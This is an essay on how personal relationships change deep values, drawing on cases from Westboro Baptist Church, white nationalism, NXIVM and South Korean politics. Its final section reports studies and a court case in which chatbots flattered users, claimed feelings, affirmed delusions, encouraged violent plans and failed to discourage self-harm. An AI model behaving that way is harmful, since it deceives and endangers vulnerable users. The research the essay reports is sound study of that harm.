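Phelps-Roper's grandfather, Fred Phelps, founded the church in 1955, and it never had more than about 100 members, most of them his children and grandchildren. Members owned most of the houses around the church and shared a fenced courtyard behind them. Phelps-Roper joined her first picket at five. As an adult she worked in the family law firm beside her mother, Shirley, who planned the pickets and taught her that even the smallest dissent was rebellion against God.

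The church allowed its children contact with the outside world. Phelps-Roper attended public schools and a secular university, read Stephen King and gave hundreds of interviews. She was friendly with classmates and teachers, but believed they were either evil or deluded and had nothing to offer her. She laughed and sang in front of angry crowds. Twenty years of contact with people who disagreed had not shaken her faith.

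She had a great deal to lose by leaving. She explained in Michigan Public's *How Twitter Helped Change The Mind Of A Westboro Baptist Church Member* (2019) that members treat people who leave as the worst of sinners and pretend not to see them in the street.

### From insults to friendship

In 2009 Phelps-Roper volunteered to tweet for the church. That September she sent a tweet about repentant Jews to David Abitbol, a web developer in Jerusalem who had founded the blog Jewlicious. He replied that her ministry was a joke. But Abitbol had learned from once running a directory of hate sites that the best way to deal with hateful people was to relate to them as human beings, so he tried to be so nice that she would find it hard to hate him. She thought he was evil and was especially wary of his friendliness, but he made her laugh.

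Twitter also encouraged her to be gentler. A 140-character tweet had little room for both an insult and a Bible verse, and personal attacks brought so many angry replies that discussion broke down. She began to joke with her critics, read their posts about meals and babies, and worry about them. When a Canadian student who had interviewed her went into hospital with a brain infection, she showed him more concern than many of his friends at home did. When the actress Brittany Murphy died at 32 in December 2009, other church members celebrated, but Phelps-Roper could not bring herself to thank God for it on Twitter.

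Her contact with outsiders was remote but very frequent. In March 2011 alone she posted more than 2,000 tweets. She felt that she was joining a community, and told the radio programme Fresh Air, in an interview republished by Michigan Public, that this was when she first felt ashamed of what she was doing. Her contact with outsiders resembled the intensive interaction that other converts had with believers, except that her correspondents were not working together and had no shared creed to offer her.

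Phelps-Roper met Abitbol twice in 2010, when the church picketed events he was attending. They debated doctrine at the first meeting and exchanged gifts at the second. They had already been writing to each other for months, and she found him much the same in person as on Twitter.

### The sign she stopped carrying

In October 2010 Phelps-Roper was still urging Abitbol to repent. He kept questioning her, and one day asked about a sign demanding the death penalty for gay people, a demand the church based on Leviticus. Abitbol pointed out that Jesus had told whoever was without sin to cast the first stone. He also knew that her mother had given birth to a child before marriage, a sin that the Old Testament also punishes with death.

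Counter-protesters often mentioned this child, and the church's standard answer was that Shirley had repented, while gay people marched in pride parades. Abitbol replied that executed people would have no chance to repent. Phelps-Roper took the problem to her mother, who said that the Epistle to the Romans called gay people worthy of death and that this was good enough for the church. Phelps-Roper did not accept this answer, and for the first time she knew that she disagreed. She quietly stopped carrying the sign, and also stopped talking to Abitbol.

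The argument had changed her mind on only one point, and she still believed many of the other signs. But three months after leaving the church, she told the journalist Jeff Chu that her doubts had started with that argument. They then spread to a sign claiming that gay people could not repent, according to the extracts in Tucson Weekly's *I Don't Believe Anymore That Westboro Baptist Church Has A Monopoly On Truth* (2013).

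Abitbol's argument probably worked partly because it relied on things Phelps-Roper already believed. Church members were supposed to justify everything they did from the Bible, and before she first picketed a military funeral she had asked her mother to take her through the relevant passages. Contradicting scripture was therefore a serious fault by the church's own standards. Such an argument would have had less effect in a group like Amy's yoga movement, whose leaders told her to stop intellectualizing when she expressed doubts.

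### An anonymous friend

In February 2011 an anonymous user sent Phelps-Roper an angry tweet. Her friendly reply disarmed him, and he began to ask about her life. They moved to the chat function of an online word game, where he told her to call him C.G. She learned that he was a lawyer, but not how old he was or where he lived.

Whenever the church celebrated a death, C.G. asked her to think of the family who would see her rejoicing, rather than arguing from scripture. She had heard this objection many times, but it had never affected her as it did coming from him. "I just really liked him," she told Chen. He also recommended bands and novels, and her younger sister Grace was annoyed to notice her taste in music changing.

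That July, a photograph of a starving child in Somalia made Phelps-Roper burst into tears at her desk. Her mother looked at the same pictures and wrote a blog post thanking God for the famine. When Murphy died, Phelps-Roper had taken her own sadness as a sign that something was wrong with her, but now she wondered whether the problem was the church.

The church forbade young women to have romances with outsiders. On 30 September, after a dream in which she embraced C.G. in front of the church, she told him that they could not talk any more. Their whole relationship was in writing until they first met, about six months after she left the church. They later married.

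### Conflict and departure

Meanwhile the church was changing. In April 2011 her eldest brother and another member, Steve Drain, emailed her parents and, by her account, accused her mother of overreaching her authority. A group of nine male elders took control, her mother lost most of her role, and the rules for women became stricter. At 26, Phelps-Roper had to show her new clothes to her father and brother for approval. In February 2012 Drain urged members to tweet faked pictures of themselves picketing Whitney Houston's funeral, which embarrassed Phelps-Roper because the Bible forbids lying. In April the church expelled one of her cousins, even though some members objected and expulsion had normally required a unanimous vote.

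Drain disputes much of this. He told Chen that he remembered no objections to the expulsion, and that other members had taken over some of the work of Phelps-Roper's mother to lighten her load. Whatever the elders intended, Phelps-Roper came to see them as arrogant and cruel. She was struck that Abitbol and C.G. had said much the same about how the church treated everyone else.

On 4 July 2012, Megan Phelps-Roper was painting a basement and listening to a song by a band C.G. had recommended when she first thought that the church might be wrong about everything. She told her sister Grace the next day. Grace replied that they would lose their family, go to hell and have no purpose in life. They argued about it for months, partly by text message, and in October Grace agreed to leave. They began moving their belongings to the house of a former teacher. On 11 November another member's wife revealed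 the plan to their parents in a letter, and the sisters left that day.

### Argument, friendship and the church's own conduct

Chen found that Phelps-Roper left because of a combination of events on Twitter, in the church and in her own life, rather than the single decisive moment he had expected. On the Longform podcast, however, he said that social media "really did cause her to leave the church." The first account has better support, because other young members left without help from social media. The church lost 20 members between 2004 and 2011, most of them in their teens and twenties, according to The Independent's *Escape from Westboro*. Phelps-Roper was the first of the family on Twitter and began using it seriously only in 2009. Her cousin Libby left around then, after the church picketed the funeral of a friend's husband. Phelps-Roper might eventually have left even if she had never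 met Abitbol or C.G.

The elders' conduct helps explain why Megan Phelps-Roper left when she did, in 2012. It made the church seem to her less like a divine institution and more like a group of men who wanted control. But it does not explain why she turned against the pickets. In 2009 she had balked at celebrating a death, and she had rejected a sign before the elders took over. If she had resented only the elders, she could have kept picketing and hoped for her mother to regain influence. After a student asked her, in her last weeks as a member, whether she ever got tired of it, she wrote in her journal, "If I believed it, I could do it forever."

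The influence of argument is harder to separate from that of friendship. Abitbol's point about repentance went a step beyond what the counter-protesters had said, so it might have troubled Phelps-Roper even if a stranger had made it. C.G.'s objections were old ones, but they now came from a different person. This is better evidence that her affection for him made his argument persuasive, although by then she had already found the church wrong once and may have been readier to listen. She may also give him too much credit. She and C.G. were living together by the time she spoke to Chen, and she told Publishers Weekly (2019) that her memoir grew out of an essay she wrote for him as a Christmas present.

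As in the Unification Church, the personal bond formed before beliefs changed. But the student who left the Unification Church for his wife's sake stopped believing after he stopped seeing other believers. Phelps-Roper lost her belief while still living among believers, nine months after she had last heard from C.G. and longer after she had last talked with Abitbol. By then she was raising C.G.'s and Abitbol's objections herself.

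Megan Phelps-Roper changed the order of her deepest values as well as her beliefs about how to help people. She had always wanted to save people, and still did. She compared picketing to shouting at a driver who is backing into traffic. But she had also put obedience to God above human feelings, which the church dismissed as idols. By the summer of 2012 she was asking her sister Grace whether they really wanted God to hurt people, and she was prepared to lose her family over the answer.

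Online messages alone did not complete the change. For months after leaving, she was so afraid of God's anger that she kept imagining her car veering off the road. She and Grace spoke at Abitbol's festival in California and befriended an Orthodox rabbi's family there. Her fear faded slowly as she met more of the people she had once condemned.

### Derek Black and the Friday dinners

Adrianne Black, who then went by the name Derek, also left a movement that her family helped to lead, but her critics knew her in person. Her father is a former grand wizard of the Ku Klux Klan who founded Stormfront, a large white nationalist website. As a teenager she ran its children's site, and later she hosted a radio show. In 2010 she enrolled at New College of Florida, a small liberal college, where she hid her views and made friends. Fellow students exposed her in 2011, and most shunned her. According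 to The Forward, Matthew Stevenson, the only Orthodox Jew at the college, invited her to his Friday Shabbat dinners several months later.

Stevenson avoided the subject of white nationalism, and Black recalls in Fresh Air's *How A Rising Star Of White Nationalism Broke Free From The Movement* that she attended for two years without it coming up. He wanted her to think of a person she knew when her family talked about Jews.

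Other friends did the arguing. Allison Gornik, Stevenson's suitemate, at first avoided the dinners because Black attended, according to New College of Florida's *We didn’t get it then, but we get it now*. She later set out to understand Black's beliefs well enough to dismantle them (American University's *Stand Up and Stand Firm*). Some of the debate took place in an email thread that the Catholic magazine *America* calls contentious. Black cited studies that supposedly showed racial differences in intelligence, and friends replied with newer, better ones and explained the statistics.

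In New Jersey Jewish News' *‘The Klansman’s Son’*, Black explains that she had been willing to give up any particular claim that someone could disprove, because she did not think this endangered her whole worldview. She gave up one claim after another, and renounced white nationalism in 2013. In her public letter, which Religion & Politics quotes, she also objected that the movement told her whom she could be friends with.

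Black now says that nobody changes a deeply held belief by listening to a debate. Her case suggests that private argument among friends can be more effective, at least over a year or two.

Black dislikes the popular version of her story, in which kindness alone converted her. In the 2024 talk published as Chicago Humanities' *Adrianne Black*, she calls Stevenson's dinners absolutely essential but says that the anger on campus made her go to them. Stevenson already knew her, and they had about 30 friends in common. Phelps-Roper had met far more anger since childhood and enjoyed it. Anger probably affected Black differently because she already cared about many of the people who condemned her. Similarly, Phelps-Roper felt ashamed only after she began to feel that she belonged among her critics.

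### How far two cases can be trusted

Phelps-Roper's case alone is enough to disprove the claim that only physical immersion changes deep values. She and C.G. formed an emotional bond entirely through text, and after that she began to take seriously arguments she had long dismissed. But neither her case nor Black's can show how often this happens. Both women are articulate, grew up as spokespeople for their movements and later wrote memoirs. They had also learned that they should be able to justify their beliefs, which may have made them unusually open to argument. Black says psychologists regularly cite her as proof of theories that contradict one another.

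Nobody has counted the similar conversations that failed. Phelps-Roper had more than 7,000 followers by the end of March 2011, and only a few of the people who argued with her seem to have made much difference. Other church members joined Twitter and stayed in the church. Since leaving, she has sent her family letters, gifts and biblical arguments, and thinks some have had an effect, but most of her family are still members. Black tried to change her father's mind and failed, even though they had been close all her life.

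Contact with the church can also convert its critics. Drain first came to Topeka in 2000 to make a sceptical documentary about it, and joined with his family the following year.

Both women were also moving towards views that most people around them already held. When Phelps-Roper announced her departure on Twitter, many people encouraged and praised her, and strangers offered the sisters help wherever they went. Far fewer people would welcome someone moving towards an outlook as unpopular as Westboro's.

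## When the person influenced is rich or powerful: NXIVM and President Park Geun-hye

Most of the converts described so far had little money and no authority over other people. Clare Bronfman inherited part of the Seagram liquor fortune, and Park Geun-hye became president of South Korea in 2013. Each relied for years on an adviser who exploited her money or her office, and she kept relying on that adviser when other people objected. Courts later examined both relationships in detail, so there is unusually good evidence of what the two women did. The evidence of what they valued is weaker, because the judges were deciding Bronfman's prison sentence and whether to remove Park from office.

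### One family, one course and two outcomes

NXIVM, a company based near Albany, New York, sold workshops as executive coaching and self-help. Members called its founder, Keith Raniere, "the Vanguard." They paid thousands of dollars for courses and could earn payments or services by enrolling others. Garaufis (2020), the federal judge who sentenced Bronfman, describes the company as a pyramid scheme in his *Sentencing Memorandum*.

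Thousands of people took NXIVM's courses over two decades. To show how respectable it had seemed, Bronfman's lawyers, Sullivan and Levin (2020), mention doctors, judges and professors in *Sentencing Memorandum of Clare Bronfman*, including a justice of the Arkansas Supreme Court and a former US surgeon general. These examples show that successful people enrolled, but taking a course is a much smaller step than giving up a career or a fortune.

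The Bronfman family included both kinds of client. Clare's older sister, Sara, was having personal difficulties when a friend persuaded her to take a 16-day course. Their father, Edgar, had agreed to take a course too if hers helped her. He took one several months later and was impressed, and he and Sara recommended NXIVM to Clare, who took her first course in 2003. By October of that year, Edgar had turned against NXIVM, and Forbes magazine quoted him calling it a cult, but Clare was becoming more involved.

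Clare had grown up largely with nannies and at boarding school, and since 2000 she had lived alone in a remote Dutch town, training as a show jumper. She was successful, and would later rank twelfth in the United States, but she lacked confidence and had begun to find the sport cruel. She felt accepted among NXIVM's members. Like many of the first American converts to the Unification Church, she was at a turning point and had few close outside ties when she met the company. Sullivan and Levin were asking for a lenient sentence, so they had reason to present her as lonely and well-meaning. Her riding coach described her similarly, but he was also writing in her support.

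She gave up her old life in stages. In 2005 she bought a farm in Albany, where she could ride and be near other members. She later retired most of her horses, volunteered for NXIVM, and joined its executive board in 2009. Raniere became her mentor in business and finance, and one of the few people she felt she could confide in. According to her lawyers, she had been ashamed and afraid of her wealth, and he had already mentored others from similar backgrounds. Her wealth was thus both a reason to recruit her and one of the problems he offered to help her with.

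Clare eventually gave NXIVM and Raniere's other ventures more than $100 million. Her lawyers say the money went on patents, commodities, loans and lawsuits, and that she believed she was improving people's lives. Judge Garaufis did not find that she had knowingly paid for Raniere's crimes, and he made no finding about how much Sara gave. Journalists have published larger estimates for the two sisters together, but these are less authoritative than a figure accepted in court.

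### Ranks, confessions and collateral

In 2015 Raniere created a secret society called DOS, in which women known as masters recruited others known as slaves, who were then expected to recruit slaves of their own. The masters often approached women who felt they were rising too slowly in NXIVM. They described DOS as a women's empowerment group and concealed from most recruits that Raniere led it.

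DOS required recruits to hand over "collateral" to prevent them from leaving or talking. It included sexually explicit photographs, rights to property, and letters or videos containing confessions, true or false, that would damage their families and friends. In Zablocki's account of brainwashing, repeated confession wears down a person's old identity. A false confession is less likely to do that, but it is just as useful for blackmail.

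A jury convicted Raniere of sex trafficking, racketeering and other crimes, and he was sentenced to 120 years in prison. Bronfman was convicted only of conspiring to harbour an immigrant for financial gain and fraudulently using a dead woman's identification, after pleading guilty to both. Garaufis accepted that the evidence did not show she had known about DOS before June 2017. Fear of exposure through collateral therefore cannot explain why she stayed for the 14 years before that.

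However, Bronfman herself had used a milder form of pressure. She helped a woman obtain a visa on the promise of $3,600 a month from a fitness company linked to NXIVM, then barely paid her. When the woman complained that she could not support herself, Bronfman led her to believe that the woman's own "personal issues" had caused the company's difficulties. Members of Nichiren Shoshu also learned to blame themselves for their misfortunes, but their leaders did not owe them wages. The woman later joined DOS. The judge found no sign that Bronfman knew this, but thought Bronfman's treatment of the woman had made her easier to recruit.

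### A father on the enemy side

After the Forbes article, Raniere reportedly saw Edgar Bronfman as siding with the enemy and wanted access to his email. A NXIVM member testified that she gave Clare a file containing spying software, which Clare emailed to her father several times. He never opened it. Clare then installed the software on his computer herself from a USB drive, and the member read his email regularly, mostly at Raniere's request.

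Clare's lawyers called this unproven and a family dispute. Garaufis believed the witness, but a judge at sentencing need only find a fact more likely than not, a lower standard than for a conviction. Documents also showed how she treated other critics. In 2008 she wrote to a friend of her father's, who she thought had political connections, to ask whether prosecutors could charge Rick Ross, a prominent critic of NXIVM. She paid more than $400,000 to a Canadian firm that investigated Ross and others. According to the IRS, NXIVM's lawyers produced altered videotapes in a lawsuit against a former student, with the false claim that they were unedited.

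The son whose mother called him a fanatic for joining the Unification Church could only write back, but Clare Bronfman was rich enough to put her critics under surveillance and sue them. Her wealth also removed some of the usual reasons for staying in such a group. She did not depend on NXIVM for a job or a house, and could have left at any time with most of the comforts of her old life. But she stood to lose her friends, her sense of purpose and her mentor.

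A complete break with her family does not explain why she stayed either, because she and her father began to reconcile by 2012. She helped care for him in the last years of his life, and he asked her to make medical decisions for him if he became unable to. Unlike the student who gave up the Unification Church for his wife's sake, she remained on NXIVM's board while repairing a close relationship with a father who had publicly condemned the group.

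### Did Clare Bronfman's deep values change?

In the summer of 2017, news of DOS spread among NXIVM's members, and Bronfman received emails from women asking for the return of their collateral, including nude photographs. That September, Raniere sent her a draft letter threatening one of these women with criminal investigations. Bronfman forwarded it to an associate in Mexico within half an hour, and a Mexican lawyer sent it to the woman the next day, almost word for word.

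In December she issued a statement calling DOS a sorority that had benefited its members. She later went to live with Raniere in Mexico, and after his arrest put $13.8 million into a trust for his and his co-defendants' legal fees. Even after a six-week trial had made the details public, she told the court that he had greatly changed her life for the better. According to *Raniere, Bronfman lose federal appeals in NXIVM case*, the four other defendants who pleaded guilty all later broke with him.

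One explanation is that Bronfman's values had not changed but she was mistaken about the facts. She had become a vegetarian at about nine because she did not want to harm animals, and friends from before NXIVM remembered her as eager to help people. If she thought that DOS was harmless and that its accusers were criminals, she could defend Raniere without giving up these values. Her lawyers say that NXIVM's own lawyers assured her there was nothing to worry about. After the trial, a loyal follower could still dispute the evidence. In 2025 a federal appeals court rejected Raniere's claim that the government had planted child pornography on a hard drive, finding that he had identified no new evidence (Bloomberg Law, *NXIVM Leader Raniere's Sex-Trafficking Convictions Affirmed Anew*, 2025). His lawyers repeated the allegation to the US Supreme Court in the *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*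 (Sullivan and Blum, 2026). But even someone who believed the allegation would have to explain the women's emails and the letters Bronfman had helped to send.

The other explanation is that she had come to value loyalty to Raniere for its own sake. This fits her apparent wish not to learn more. A senior member testified that Bronfman avoided learning more about DOS than she needed to, and in 2008 she had told her father's friend that she did not want to know how he would stop Ross. A person who simply wants to help others has good reason to find out whether she is hurting them. Garaufis called her blindness willful and sentenced her to 81 months in prison, three times the top of the recommended range.

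The second explanation is more convincing for her conduct in 2017. By then she had repeatedly put Raniere's interests above other people's safety and privacy, including her father's. It is much less clear whether her other aims had changed. She still wanted to do good with her inheritance, but she seems to have let Raniere decide what counted as good. In this she resembles Zablocki's deployable agent, but we can't be sure she was one without more evidence of whether her opinions changed whenever Raniere's did.

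### Park Geun-hye and the Choi family

Park Geun-hye was 22 in August 1974, when a gunman trying to shoot her father, the military ruler Park Chung-hee, killed her mother. She took over her mother's duties as first lady. After the killing, Choi Tae-min, a former Buddhist monk and Presbyterian pastor in his sixties, befriended her. He led the Church of Eternal Life, a small sect that combined Buddhism, Christianity and Korean shamanism. Her father's intelligence chief shot her father dead in 1979. Choi remained her mentor until he died in 1994.

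Choi's daughter, Choi Soon-sil, became Park's confidante in turn. Soon-sil's husband, Chung Yoon-hoi, was Park's chief of staff when she was a member of parliament. In a Japanese analysis of Park's downfall, Okuzono attributes it partly to the unusual personal relationships she formed because of her tragic early life. The explanation is plausible, but it is an interpretation made after the scandal, and many people who lose their parents do not go on to give a friend's family access to government.

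Park's tie to Choi Soon-sil became a national scandal in 2016. In March 2017, the Constitutional Court's eight sitting judges voted unanimously to remove Park from office. *The Impeachment Opinion, Annotated* (The Korean, 2017) translates the summary that the acting chief justice read aloud. The court considered only some of the claims then circulating about Park and the Chois, and it did not accept all the claims it considered.

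| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| Park let Choi Soon-sil see and edit confidential government papers | Constitutional Court found this proved |
| Park pressed companies to give money and contracts that benefited Choi | Constitutional Court found this proved |
| Park punished two civil servants for getting in Choi's way | Court found that they suffered on Park's orders, but not enough evidence of the reason |
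| Park forced out the head of a newspaper | Court found no evidence that she was involved |
| Park neglected her duties when the Sewol ferry sank in 2014, killing 304 people | Court held that it could not judge this in an impeachment trial |
| Choi Tae-min used his closeness to Park to collect bribes | Allegation |
| Choi Tae-min won Park's trust by passing on messages from her dead mother | Rumour |

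Accounts of the case often rely on the last claim, because it would explain how a stranger gained so much influence over her. Choi and Park both had reasons to keep their early relationship private, and no reliable record shows what he told her.

### What Choi Soon-sil could reach

Choi held no public office, but from January 2013 to April 2016 one of Park's secretaries, Jeong Ho-seong, gave Choi cabinet papers, travel plans, reports on appointments, and notes for a meeting with the US secretary of state. Choi gave her opinion, edited documents and changed the president's schedule.

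*Korean Constitutional Court and Constitutionalism In Political Dynamics* (2018) reports that Park also appointed a culture minister, a culture vice-minister and a senior presidential secretary on Choi's recommendation. The vice-minister sometimes sent Choi classified papers and tried to work her comments into policy. Some of the people Choi recommended then used their positions to help her make money.

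The largest sums went through two foundations for culture and sport. Park told another secretary, An Jong-beom, to set them up, and large companies contributed 77.4 billion won, nearly $70 million at the time. The companies had no say in how the foundations were run. Staff there called Choi the chairperson and followed her instructions, and the foundations made contracts with businesses she owned. Park also intervened with individual firms. At Choi's request, for example, she had An ask Hyundai to buy from a car-parts maker that Choi favoured.

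Very few people could see all of this. Jeong handled the papers and An carried requests to the companies, while most of the government dealt with decisions that appeared to come from the president alone. When the newspaper Segye Ilbo published the contents of an internal presidential report about Chung, Choi's husband until 2014, Park called the leak an attack on national order and demanded that prosecutors investigate. State secrecy rules thus helped to protect Park's private friendship with Choi, although Park was breaking them by letting Choi have the papers.

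On 24 October 2016, reporters revealed that Choi had received presidential documents. Park apologized the next day, saying she had taken advice on the wording of speeches and publicity but had stopped once her office was fully staffed. But the court found that documents had continued to reach Choi until April 2016. In a second apology, on 4 November, Park said she had cut herself off from her relatives after becoming president, for fear of scandal, and had lowered her guard with a friend who had stood by her in hard times. She promised to cooperate with investigators, then refused to be questioned by prosecutors or to let them search the presidential compound (Bangkok Post, *A look at Constitutional Court ruling on Park*).

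### Decisions without a new creed

The court's findings show that Choi influenced Park's decisions, but not that she changed what Park wanted for the country. Verfassungsblog's *Impeaching Remnants of the Authoritarian Past* (2017) says that older voters supported Park overwhelmingly in 2012 because they saw her as continuing her father's legacy. They could have formed that view without knowing anything about Choi, and no finding suggests that Park gave up her father's legacy for a cause of Choi's.

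Choi had little need to change Park's values. Raniere taught a doctrine and wanted followers, whereas Choi mainly obtained contracts, jobs for associates and control of the foundations, for which she needed only Park's trust. A president who believes that a friend is honest and competent may appoint the friend's candidates while still pursuing her old aims. The result can be just as harmful, but it should be easier to reverse, because the president might change course if she learned that the friend had deceived her.

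Park may not have been deceived, however. The court found that she had helped Choi to profit, hidden Choi's role and denounced those who asked about it. Perhaps loyalty to the Chois had become a deep value, which she put above her duty to the public. She may also have been protecting her own position, since an honest answer could have ended her presidency. Bronfman remained loyal even after her loyalty had lost her money and reputation and probably lengthened her sentence, but Park's denials served both herself and her friend, so we cannot tell from them whether she acted out of loyalty, self-interest or both.

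The findings also can't show what Choi Tae-min did to Park's values decades earlier. He knew her from her early twenties, when a mentor might well have shaped them. Testing this would require letters or diaries from before and after they met. The edited documents could provide a better test of Choi Soon-sil's influence during the presidency. If she changed only Park's decisions, her influence should appear mostly in matters where she had an interest or gave advice. If she changed Park's values, Park should also have begun to decide differently on matters that Choi Soon-sil never touched.

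### What money and office change

Wealth and political office can make honest companions harder to find. Bronfman feared that people would see only her fortune, and Park kept her relatives away because they might use her position. Each then trusted one adviser far more than was wise. The accounts of their isolation come from Bronfman's defence lawyers and Park's own apology, so they may be exaggerated, but court records confirm how much each woman relied on her adviser. In some respects neither was an easy target, since both had lawyers and staff and had heard serious criticism of their advisers years before the courts intervened.

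Gatekeepers also make it harder for others to discover the adviser's influence. An ordinary convert's parents soon notice the change, but a minister who receives a presidential order cannot easily tell who wrote it, and an official who suspects that a private friend is involved may have to break the law to say so. Still, Choi's access depended on Jeong and An, who could become witnesses. In the criminal case against Choi and An, the Supreme Court of Korea (2019) had to decide whether An's work notebooks could be used as evidence. A leader who privately consulted an AI system would not need helpers like Jeong and An.

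Public office also exposed Park to people with the power and a motive to stop her. Journalists published the documents, prosecutors arrested her aides, and opposition parties moved to impeach her. Parliament passed the motion by 234 votes out of 300, with support from many members of her own party. Choi had been receiving government papers for more than three years, but Park lost office less than five months after the report of 24 October. No vote could take away Bronfman's fortune, and she kept funding Raniere despite her father's warning and press reports. After her conviction she was no longer free to act for him, but she remained loyal.

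These checks may have worked partly because Park was already weak. Her party had lost heavily in the April 2016 parliamentary election, and Okuzono notes that she was also losing authority as her single five-year term neared its end. A popular president with a large majority might have stayed in office much longer after the same report.

The court could act because Park had broken the law. It held that political incompetence and mistaken policies are not grounds for removing a president, so it declined to judge her response to the Sewol disaster. If an adviser had changed Park's deep values but she had kept her papers confidential and taken nothing from the companies, the court would have had no comparable grounds for removing her, even if every ministry had begun working towards a different goal.

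## Chatbot users drawn into delusions or extremist beliefs

Some people have spent weeks talking to a chatbot and become convinced that they were prophets, or that they had worked out how to travel faster than light. Journalists call this "AI psychosis", though it is not a medical diagnosis. It has happened even though the companies that build chatbots, unlike Keith Raniere, are not usually trying to win followers for a cause.

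Nautilus' *Why You're More Likely to Develop AI-Psychosis than to Join a Cult* (2026) describes the first case of AI psychosis to appear in a peer-reviewed journal. A 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis came to believe that her dead brother had left behind a digital version of himself that she could unlock. ChatGPT told her she was not crazy, and she ended up in hospital.

Her deep values may not have changed. She wanted her brother back, as many bereaved people do, and had acquired a false belief about how to reach him. A delusion is a belief that persists despite contrary evidence, so it concerns what is true rather than what is worth pursuing. It can ruin someone's life without changing their values, but it can also lead to a change of values, as when a man who thinks he is a prophet starts to put his mission above his family. Researchers have mostly looked for delusions, so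 their work is only indirect evidence about values.

### Nineteen users who reported harm

Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, studied 19 people who said, or whose families said, that chatbots had harmed them psychologically. Some answered a survey, and others came through the Human Line Project, a support organization for such people. Their logs contained 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, mostly with OpenAI's GPT-4o.

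The researchers, who included a psychiatrist, read samples and drew up 28 codes for things that users and chatbots did, such as expressing suicidal thoughts or claiming to be conscious. They had another AI model, Gemini 3, score every message against the codes, with the three preceding messages as context. When the researchers coded 560 messages by hand, their majority label matched the model's 78% of the time. The model agreed with them almost as well as they agreed with one another. It did much worse on a few codes, and its judgements of whether a chatbot had misrepresented its abilities were little better than chance.

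By this count, chatbots claimed or implied that they had feelings or consciousness in 21.2% of their messages, and users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of theirs. More than 80% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic, although the paper elsewhere gives the figure as more than 70%. The definition of sycophancy was broad and included summing up what the user had just said to show understanding, which chatbots did in 36% of their messages and which a good therapist also does. More tellingly, 37.5% of their messages attributed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas. Often the chatbot restated an idea, extended it a little, and then told the user how important it was.

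All 19 users expressed friendship or romantic interest towards the chatbot. When a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to do the same within the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim sentience. After either side declared romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long.

This looks like an affective bond and intensive interaction strengthening each other with no second person involved. But users who are already absorbed will probably both declare love and keep typing, so the declarations may not have lengthened the conversations. Only experiments that randomly assign people to chatbots can distinguish the two explanations.

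The bonds could also make it painful to stop using the chatbot. Users devised rituals and coded messages to carry "their" chatbot from one conversation to the next, and worried that someone would erase it. One user, who suspected that the chatbot had lied, refused to abandon it because "a better and true friend" would not leave after one fight. Unlike people leaving a cult, these users stood to lose only the chatbot, so the difficulty of leaving was almost entirely emotional.

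Such an attachment may itself be a new deep value. One user believed that an AI company had killed his AI girlfriend, and wrote that he would kill people there or die in the process. The chatbot suggested that he first try to bring her back, then take revenge if he still wanted to. The value that may be new is his care for the chatbot, which was strong enough that he considered dying for it. Wanting to avenge a loved one is an old motive, and his false belief explains why he directed it at a company. More generally, when users expressed violent thoughts, chatbots encouraged those thoughts in a third of cases and discouraged them in only a sixth.

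Like the early studies of converts, this one has no comparison group. The researchers excluded logs that showed no sign of delusion, and had no logs from people who used chatbots just as heavily without harm. Those people may have received just as much flattery. The researchers also had no diagnoses, so they could not tell who was ill before the conversations began.

### The same conversations with newer models

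Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026), in *DelusionEval*, tested whether newer models behave differently. They took 589 excerpts, each up to 20 messages long, from real conversations of 18 of these users. They gave a model the transcript up to one of the user's messages and had it write the next reply, then repeated this for the user's later messages. They used another model to check the replies for 16 of the behaviours in the earlier study.

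Every model tested gave delusional replies less often than the original chatbots had. A reply counted as delusional if it endorsed a delusion, spoke of machines awakening, or claimed feelings or powers that the chatbot lacked. The rate was 86.2% for the original replies and 15.6% for GPT-5.4, the newest full-sized OpenAI model in the test. However, the researchers had deliberately picked stretches of conversation in which the original chatbot behaved badly, so almost any fresh reply would look better. Even GPT-4o gave delusional replies only 50.3% of the time when they ran it again. Comparing GPT-5.4 with that figure is fairer and still shows a large improvement.

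Other results were less encouraging. GPT-4 Turbo, which is older than GPT-4o, scored 32.3%, so OpenAI's models got worse before improving. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 64.1%, and one version of xAI's Grok 4.20 scored 70%. Larger models were not reliably safer than smaller ones, and extra reasoning before the reply made little difference.

When the researchers added 350 earlier messages to the transcript, the share of replies that failed to discourage self-harm in a suicidal user rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. A short test can therefore make a model look safer than it is for someone who has been talking to it for weeks.

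In another respect, the test may be too harsh, because each model was given a conversation in which a different chatbot had already agreed with the user many times. A newer model might have kept the conversation from getting that far if it had taken part from the first message.

### Jaswant Singh Chail and Sarai

In one case, a criminal court heard evidence from both sides. On Christmas Day 2021, Jaswant Singh Chail, aged 19, entered the grounds of Windsor Castle armed and told a police officer he was there to kill the Queen. According to the BBC's *How a chatbot encouraged a man who wanted to kill the Queen*, he had exchanged more than 5,000 messages with Sarai, a chatbot companion he had created on the app Replika.

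*Hallucinating with AI* (Osler, 2025) quotes some of these messages from the court record. Chail believed he was a Sith assassin, a kind of villain from the Star Wars films, and wanted revenge for British troops' 1919 massacre at Jallianwala Bagh. The chatbot said it was impressed that he was an assassin and called his plan "very wise." It told him that he was not mad and that it still loved him.

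Psychiatrists disagreed about Chail's state of mind, and the judge had to resolve their conflicting evidence before sentencing him (Hilliard, 2023, *Sentencing Remarks of Mr Justice Hilliard*). A prosecution psychiatrist saw careful planning and no fundamental break with reality, while a psychiatrist who had treated Chail in hospital considered his relationship with Sarai highly relevant to a diagnosis of psychosis (BBC, 2023). Hilliard found that Chail had lost touch with reality and become psychotic (Gizmodo), and sentenced him to nine years, starting in a secure psychiatric hospital.

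Gizmodo adds that prosecutors said Chail had not decided to act until he shared his thoughts with Sarai. If they were right, the chatbot may have helped turn a fantasy into a decision. But Osler treats the delusion as Chail's own, which the chatbot then affirmed and elaborated. Nobody can know whether he would have gone ahead without the chatbot.

A friend might have been frightened, or told someone. Sarai put up no such resistance.

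### How common such conversations are

Court cases and support groups collect the worst outcomes, so they cannot show how often a chatbot has this effect. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma and McCain, who worked at Anthropic, and their colleagues (2026) classified 1.5 million conversations that people had with the company's chatbot Claude during one week of December 2025. They looked for conversations that could give users false beliefs, or in which users handed over their moral judgements or personal decisions to the chatbot.

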